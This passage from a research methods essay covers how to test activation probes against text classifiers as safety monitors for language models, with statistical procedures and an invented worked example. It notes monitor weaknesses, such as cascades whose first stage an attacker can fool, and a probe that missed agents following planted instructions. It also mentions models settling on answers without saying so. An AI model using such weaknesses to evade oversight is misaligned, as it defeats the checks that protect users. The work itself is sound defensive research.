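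In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the pooling method determined whether a probe could replace even a small text classifier. Two probes did about as well as a text classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, or slightly better. One took the highest moving average of scores along the prompt, and the other read the last token of an added question about harmful content. A third probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, did worse than a text classifier that used only 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. The researchers explain that averaging can dilute the signal from a small dangerous part of a long prompt.

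A cascade can be more accurate than its judge. If the probe and the judge make different mistakes, the probe can clear harmless texts that the judge would have flagged. With Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding 8% of requests, Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars mostly overlapped. McKenzie and colleagues sent the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median to a judge, then averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of texts to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as sending all of them, but none of their cascades beat the strongest judge.

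In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and the text classifier is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper illustrates the difference in computation with two open models. A probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a text classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

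The researchers tested their detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past Claude's safeguards. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and a weighted average of their scores did better than either. Combining two imperfect detectors often helps, so the right control is a pair of text classifiers. Adding a smaller text classifier to the Haiku classifier helped much less than adding the probe. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller text classifier's were. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, which slightly overstates how well the combinations did, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

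This resembles conditional probing with a strong text baseline. The probe did add something, but the gain may come from the larger model's better understanding of the text. The probe was even trained on labels from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, though other labels gave similar performance. To test whether better understanding explains the gain, a researcher could combine the Haiku classifier with that larger text classifier and see whether the gain is the same. The larger classifier would take far more compute to run, so the probe could be the better choice even if both gave the same gain.

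The deployment results are better evidence that a probe saves computation than that it makes a monitor more robust. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a cascade with a probe as its first stage on real traffic, without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the whole cascade would have refused 0.05% of requests. The cascade needed about 40 times less computation than a single text classifier that reads every exchange. In separate tests, people trying to defeat the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier cascade of two text classifiers. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 on average, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement.

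If an attacker's input fools the first stage, it never reaches the judge. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore warn that a cascade may do well on a fixed test set and still be easier to defeat.

### Predicting what the model has not yet written

A probe, like Raghav's for leaked secrets, may predict harmful output before the model writes it, which is an advantage over a monitor that waits for the reply. But the activations depend only on the prompt and any reasoning written so far, which a text classifier can also read. The probe's predictions therefore need to be compared with those of a text classifier that reads the same text up to the same point.

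*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for fiction. Four language models wrote 500 stories each. Another model marked the main events and recorded whether each one changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, probes predicted these properties for later events. The text-only predictors used sentence embeddings of the story up to the same point in the text.

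The probes significantly beat both main text predictors only for the next event, where their average precision was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than the better predictor's. For events at least four ahead, they still beat a constant guess based on how common each type was, and that comparison alone would have suggested that the models were predicting well ahead. Jung and colleagues note that their result concerns these particular embeddings and linear classifiers, so a better text predictor might also remove the advantage for the next event.

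*Why2Speak* (2026) probes the activations of models deciding whether to act or abstain, at several points in their reasoning. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically indistinguishable from a text-only baseline of 0.631. At the end it rose to 0.976. The paper warns that by then the activations may contain information copied from the written reasoning. The high score is therefore evidence of something beyond the text only if a text classifier given the completed reasoning scores lower.

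Chan and colleagues also tested early prediction, but only with probes. The probes' F1 rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 by the end. Even an F1 of about 50 could be useful to a monitor, but a text classifier on the prompt might match it, since some requests are much more likely to lead to refusals than others.

The same doubt applies to claims that a model decides before it reasons. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) predicted from activations whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. But anyone reading a request for tomorrow's weather would expect a tool call, so predictability alone doesn't establish an early decision. The paper's intervention is stronger evidence, because changing the activations along the decision direction reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to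 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a monitor that read the reasoning of two large models. The probes identified the final answer far earlier than the monitor did, especially on easy questions that mostly required recall. This suggests that the models had settled on an answer without saying so. But another competent model could answer many of these questions without reading any reasoning. Letting the text monitor answer the questions itself would show how much of the probes' lead is due to easy questions.

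Training can also change how early a text monitor can predict the outcome. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained a model to make its reasoning easier to monitor, then gave two text monitors and a probe the same partial reasoning. On all three benchmarks, both monitors and the probe became better at predicting whether the final reply would be safe. A developer who measures a probe's margin over text before such training should measure it again afterwards, because the text monitor may have improved more than the probe.

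A probe can respond slightly sooner than a text monitor that predicts equally well from the same partial output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a probe can score each token while the model is generating the reply, whereas a separate text classifier first has to process the token.

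## Running the comparison on a small test set

A comparison between a probe and its text-only baselines can mislead if the training data contains near-copies of the test texts, or if the test set is too small to separate methods that differ by a few points. The following procedure deals with both problems.

1. Sort the texts into groups that share a template, topic or source, and put each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.
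2. Choose the layer, pooling rule, penalties, thresholds and phrase list on the training data, then freeze them.
3. Run every method on the same test items. For each item, save its group, its label, and each method's score and decision.
4. Report the probe's margin over the best text baseline, with an interval that takes the pairing into account.
5. Run the frozen methods on data from another source and report the margin again.

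### Splitting by group

If one template produced 30 prompts and the researcher holds out a random fifth of the data, about 24 of those prompts end up in training and 6 in the test set. A probe that has memorised the template will do well on those 6. The same problem arises when the researcher splits several replies to one prompt, or the two halves of a matched pair, between training and test.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the split matters for probes that detect malicious prompts. The data came from 18 public data sets, two of which Fomin merged because they used identical system prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random five-fold splits, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each data set in turn and trained on the others. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

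Six of the data sets came with official test sets, but their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so they didn't measure how much worse the probe could do on a new source. The AUROC on these test sets was 0.997. On one data set, the probe was 94.5% accurate when it had trained on that source and 69.1% accurate when it hadn't.

Six of the sources contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe can classify those prompts correctly by identifying their source. A linear classifier on the same activations identified the correct source 89% of the time. Single-class sources don't fully explain the drop, which was also large on sources that mix both classes.

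Part of the drop in AUROC may come from how Fomin calculated it. To get 0.912, Fomin ranked together the scores of many probes. Each probe was trained on a different combination of sources, and a prompt's score depends partly on which probe produced it. With random folds, the probes are nearly identical, so their scores are more comparable.

### Choosing everything on the training data

A researcher can choose a layer without touching the test set by rotating through the training groups. For each layer, the researcher trains on all groups but one, scores the group left out, repeats this for each group, and averages the results. Tsatsos did this separately for each test fold. The selected layer for Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 27 to 45 across folds, which shows that a few hundred prompts only weakly determine the best layer. Using one fixed layer per model gave much the same results.

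With very few unsafe examples, even this rotation uses up too much data. Tyagi and Heimersheim set no positive examples aside for validation. For their spam probe, they took the layer from an earlier study and repeated the training with several random splits to see how much the result varied.

Setting a threshold requires a minimum number of safe examples. Suppose a threshold would wrongly flag 5% of safe traffic. The chance that 59 independent safe texts all score below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A researcher who sets the threshold at the highest of 59 safe scores can therefore be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 safe texts. Gao (2026) derives the 59-example minimum in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* and declines to set a threshold in one experiment with only 23 independent safe examples.

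The guarantee holds only for traffic like the calibration data. Gao also tested probes on an AI agent that read tool outputs containing planted instructions. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate gave 19% to 20% on the test data. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions.

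When a language model is the judge, its prompt is another choice to make on training data. Fomin tried four prompts with the same judge, which detected between 11% and 93% of the attacks hidden in outside data, depending on the prompt. False positive rates ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%.

### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

Cross-validation is attractive for small data sets because it tests on every example once. The k fold scores are not independent, although researchers often treat them as if they were and divide their standard deviation by √k to get a standard error. With equal folds, any two training sets share (k − 2)/(k − 1) of their examples, which is 75% for five folds and 89% for ten. Each fold's test examples are also used to train the probes for all the other folds, so one odd group of texts can shift several scores at once.

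Tsatsos uses eight folds, and any two share six of their seven training groups. He calls his intervals nominal and warns that they are too narrow by an amount that nobody can estimate from a single data set. His probes beat the best text classifier in all eight folds. If the methods were equally good and the folds independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the folds share training data, so that figure doesn't apply.

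Examples from the same group cause a similar problem. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health studies in which each person contributes 8 to 30 recordings and nothing predicts the person's diagnosis. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of these studies. Treating every recording as independent gave false alarms in 70% to 80%, and adding more people didn't help. Resampling people, with each person's recordings kept together, around the cross-validated score still gave 10% to 17%. Shuffling the diagnoses between people and rerunning the whole analysis gave 2.5% to 10%. These rates are rough because each comes from 40 to 60 simulated studies, but the differences between the methods are large. In a safety data set, templates correspond to people and prompts to recordings.

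Cross-validation works for making choices and for a first estimate, but the confidence interval should come from separate test groups. If the data set is too small to set any aside, the researcher can report each fold's score and a p-value from a permutation test that reruns the full procedure for each shuffle.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests four methods on 200 responses, each to a different prompt. Sixty of the responses are unsafe. All figures in this example are invented.

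| Method | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0 of 60 | 0 of 140 | 70% |
| Length rule | 42 of 60 | 18 of 140 | 82% |
| Phrase check | 54 of 60 | 14 of 140 | 90% |
| Probe | 56 of 60 | 10 of 140 | 93% |

The probe's accuracy is 23 points above the constant answer and 11 points above the length rule, but only 3 points, or 6 responses, above the best text baseline. The researcher compares the two methods item by item to judge whether a difference of 6 responses could be luck.

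| | Phrase check right | Phrase check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 173 | 13 |
| Probe wrong | 7 | 7 |

The 180 responses on which both methods are right or both are wrong don't favour either method. If the two were equally accurate, each of the other 20 responses would be equally likely to favour the probe or the phrase check, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7:

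p = 2 · [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,7)] / 2²⁰ = 2 · 137,980 / 1,048,576 = 0.26.

C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 20. Two equally accurate methods would produce a split this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the test set doesn't establish that the probe is better.

The exact test raises fewer false alarms than its nominal level allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2.0%. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Here the mid-p value is 0.263 − 0.074 = 0.19, which leads to the same conclusion.

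An interval is more informative than the p-value. If the probe alone is right on b items and the phrase check alone on c, out of n, then

margin = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The probe scores 3.0 points higher than the phrase check, with a standard error of 2.2, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points. The probe could be slightly worse than the phrase check or several points better.

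### How many test items a small gap needs

A study's *power* is the probability that it finds a significant difference when there is one. Let δ be the true gap in accuracy and p_d the share of items on which exactly one method is right. An approximation from Connor (1987), as given in *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, puts the number of items needed for 80% power at the 5% level at

n = (1.96·√p_d + 0.84·√(p_d − δ²))² / δ².

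In the example, p_d is 20/200, or 0.10. For a gap of 0.03, the formula gives (0.620 + 0.265)² / 0.0009, or about 870 items. The other figures in this table come from the same formula.

| Items on which exactly one method is right | 2-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 430 | 155 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 630 |

Methods that rarely disagree need fewer items, because there is less noise for the gap to overcome.

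With 200 items and a true gap of 3 points, the power is only about 27%. A significant result from such a small study would probably exaggerate the gap, because with 20 disagreements the split has to be at least 15 to 5 to reach significance, which is a gap of 5 points. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar case with 500 items, 10% disagreement and a true gap of 2 points. The power was about 25%, and the significant results overstated the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average.

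Card and colleagues also warn against calculating power from the gap just observed in a study. The figure of 870 assumes a true gap of 3 points, but the example leaves the true gap very uncertain. When planning a test set, a researcher should choose the smallest gap that would matter in practice and estimate the rate of disagreement from the training groups.

### The responses that the phrase check gets wrong

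The 20 responses that the phrase check gets wrong provide only weak evidence of the probe's value. Six are unsafe responses it missed, and 14 are safe responses it flagged. The probe gets 4 of the 6 and 9 of the 14 right, an accuracy of 65%, while always answering "safe" gets 14 of the 20 right, or 70%. The probe does better on balanced accuracy, at (4/6 + 9/14)/2 = 65.5% compared with 50%, but the standard error on so few items is about 12 points.

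The selection also distorts the comparison. The phrase check scores 0% because the researcher chose only responses it got wrong. On the probe's 14 errors, the probe would score 0% and the phrase check 50%. Among the phrase check's 20 errors, every unsafe response lacks the listed phrases and every safe one contains at least one, so a probe that relies partly on those phrases will do unusually badly. Mislabelled responses also tend to end up in this set, because the phrase check is marked wrong when it classifies one correctly, so someone should recheck all 20 labels.

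Both methods are wrong on the same 7 responses. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 20 × 14/200, or 1.4. As before, this could mean that both methods rely on the same cue or that some responses are mislabelled.

Grouping the responses by what the phrase check *answered*, instead of by whether it was right, avoids most of these problems.

| Phrase check's answer | Unsafe responses that the probe flags | Safe responses that the probe flags |
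|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 52 of 54 | 5 of 14 |
| Not flagged | 4 of 6 | 5 of 126 |

Within each row, the phrase check gives every response the same result, so it can't separate unsafe responses from safe ones. Among the 132 responses that it passed, the probe flags 67% of the unsafe ones and 4% of the safe ones. If the probe's nine flags had been assigned to these responses at random, four or more would have landed on unsafe ones only about once in 7,000 tries. The probe therefore detects something that the phrase check misses, even though its higher overall accuracy could be luck. This analysis is a crude form of conditional probing and shares its limitation, since length or a phrase missing from the list might account for the four extra catches. The researcher should repeat the analysis with a trained text classifier, which the example lacks.

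An operator could also use both detectors. Flagging a response when either one fires catches 54 + 4 = 58 of the 60 unsafe responses and gives 14 + 5 = 19 false alarms. Its accuracy is 89.5%, lower than either detector alone, because it adds more false alarms than catches. Flagging only when both fire catches 52, with 5 false alarms and an accuracy of 93.5%.

The mix of traffic matters more than these accuracies. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe, adding the probe to the phrase check catches about 7 more unsafe responses per 100,000 and flags about 3,600 more safe ones. The researcher should also lower the probe's threshold until it gives 19 false alarms on the test set. If the probe alone then catches 58 unsafe responses, the phrase check adds nothing.

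### The paired bootstrap for AUROC

A *paired bootstrap* can test a difference in AUROC, unlike McNemar's test, which compares decisions. The bootstrap treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it, keeping both methods' scores for each drawn item.

```
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw 60 unsafe and 140 safe test items, with replacement
    a = AUROC of the probe's scores on the drawn items
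    t = AUROC of the text classifier's scores on the same items
    save a - t
sort the 2,000 saved values
drop the lowest 50 and the highest 50
the range of the rest is the 95% interval for the margin
```

Using the same drawn items for both methods gives a smaller standard error for the difference, because a hard item tends to lower both AUROCs and its effect partly cancels. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the two have a correlation of 0.6 across resamples, the standard error of the difference is 0.02·√(2 − 2·0.6), or about 0.018. Drawing items separately for each method would give about 0.028.

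For the same reason, comparing two separate intervals is a poor substitute. Two methods can differ clearly on the same items even when their intervals overlap, so the overlap that Tsatsos found for Llama on OR-Bench doesn't rule out a real difference.

For balanced accuracy or F1, Card and colleagues suggest a randomisation test. The researcher swaps the two methods' outputs on roughly half the items, chosen at random, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these differences at least as large as the original one.

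These tests all assume independent items. Suppose the 200 responses came from 20 templates with 10 prompts each, and the difference between the methods had a correlation of 0.5 within templates. The responses would then carry about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 36, independent ones, and the researcher should draw or swap whole templates instead of individual responses. The bootstrap keeps both trained classifiers fixed, so its interval leaves out the variation from training them.

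### Picking the best on the test set

Reporting the best layer's accuracy, as Kazei did, can inflate the result by as much as the probe's 3-point margin in the example. On 200 items, the measured accuracy of a probe with a true accuracy of 93% has a standard error of 1.8 points. The best of ten equally good layers would therefore score up to 2.8 points too high on average, and the best of thirty up to 3.7.

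A paired interval doesn't correct this. The resamples come from the same items on which the winning layer scored well by chance, so the whole interval shifts upwards with the score. Alve's simulations show the effect on p-values. When Alve chose the best of eight methods before shuffling the labels, the test gave false positives in 24% of the data sets that had no signal. Repeating the choice for every shuffle reduced this to 4%. Both rates are imprecise because there were only 25 to 30 simulated data sets per setting.

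Picking the best text baseline on the test set, as with Tsatsos's four text inputs, makes the margin slightly too small. A researcher who also picks the layer this way, which makes the margin too large, can't rely on the two biases to cancel, because there are usually far more layers than baselines to choose from.

### Testing on another source

The last step is to run the frozen probe and the frozen text baselines on data that someone else collected. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, trained their spam probe on emails and also tested it on text messages. The new data should contain both safe and unsafe texts, because AUROC can't be computed from only one class. Unsafe texts alone give a detection rate, and safe texts alone give a false positive rate.

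One extra source may not be enough, because the result depends heavily on which source it is. *Latent Undertow* held out each of 29 data sets in turn, and the probes' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across them, compared with 0.01 across ordinary cross-validation folds. Some of that spread comes from the threshold, because 22 of the data sets contain only one class and a badly placed threshold gives high accuracy on one class and low accuracy on the other.

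The margin can change as much as the score, as it did when Tsatsos moved from XSTest to OR-Bench. The researcher should therefore also report the text baselines on the new source, along with the results at the frozen threshold. If the probe fails there, standard remedies may not help much. Fomin tried seven, including reweighting the training data and removing the directions that identify each source, and the best raised accuracy on held-out sources by 0.7 points.

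### What to report

A short table is enough for readers to check the comparison.

| Item | Entry for the invented example |
|---|---|
| Test set | 60 unsafe and 140 safe responses, each to a different prompt |
| Choices made on training data | Layer, pooling, penalties, thresholds, phrase list |
| Constant answer | 70% accuracy, 50% balanced accuracy |
| Best text baseline | Phrase check: 54 of 60 caught, 14 of 140 flagged, 90% accuracy |
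| Probe | 56 of 60 caught, 10 of 140 flagged, 93% accuracy |
| Margin over text | 3.0 points, 95% interval −1.4 to 7.4 |
| Disagreements | Probe alone right on 13, phrase check alone on 7, exact p = 0.26 |
| Responses that the phrase check passed | Probe flags 4 of 6 unsafe and 5 of 126 safe |
| Another source | Not yet tested |

Gao argues that developers should claim no more for a probe than the evidence supports. A claim that a probe works as an alarm must meet the strictest standard, which includes a threshold fixed in advance and a false alarm rate measured on the unit that an operator reviews, such as a whole conversation. None of the four settings that Gao examined met this standard.

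The same approach gives a permitted sentence for each pattern of results. The invented example matches the third row.

| Result | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| The probe does no better than with shuffled labels | "We found no evidence that the probe predicts the label." |
| The probe beats shuffled labels but scores below the best text baseline, with the whole interval under zero | "The probe predicts the label, but a text-only method does it better." |
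| The interval for the margin includes zero | "The probe predicts the label, but we can't tell whether it is more accurate than the best text-only method." |
| The whole interval is above zero, on the original source only | "On data like its training data, the probe beats the text-only methods we tried." |
| The whole interval is above zero on other sources too | "The probe beats the text-only methods we tried, including on the new sources we tested." |
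| The probe also keeps to its false alarm limit on realistic traffic, at a threshold fixed in advance | "On this kind of traffic, the probe catches this share of unsafe responses at this false positive rate." |
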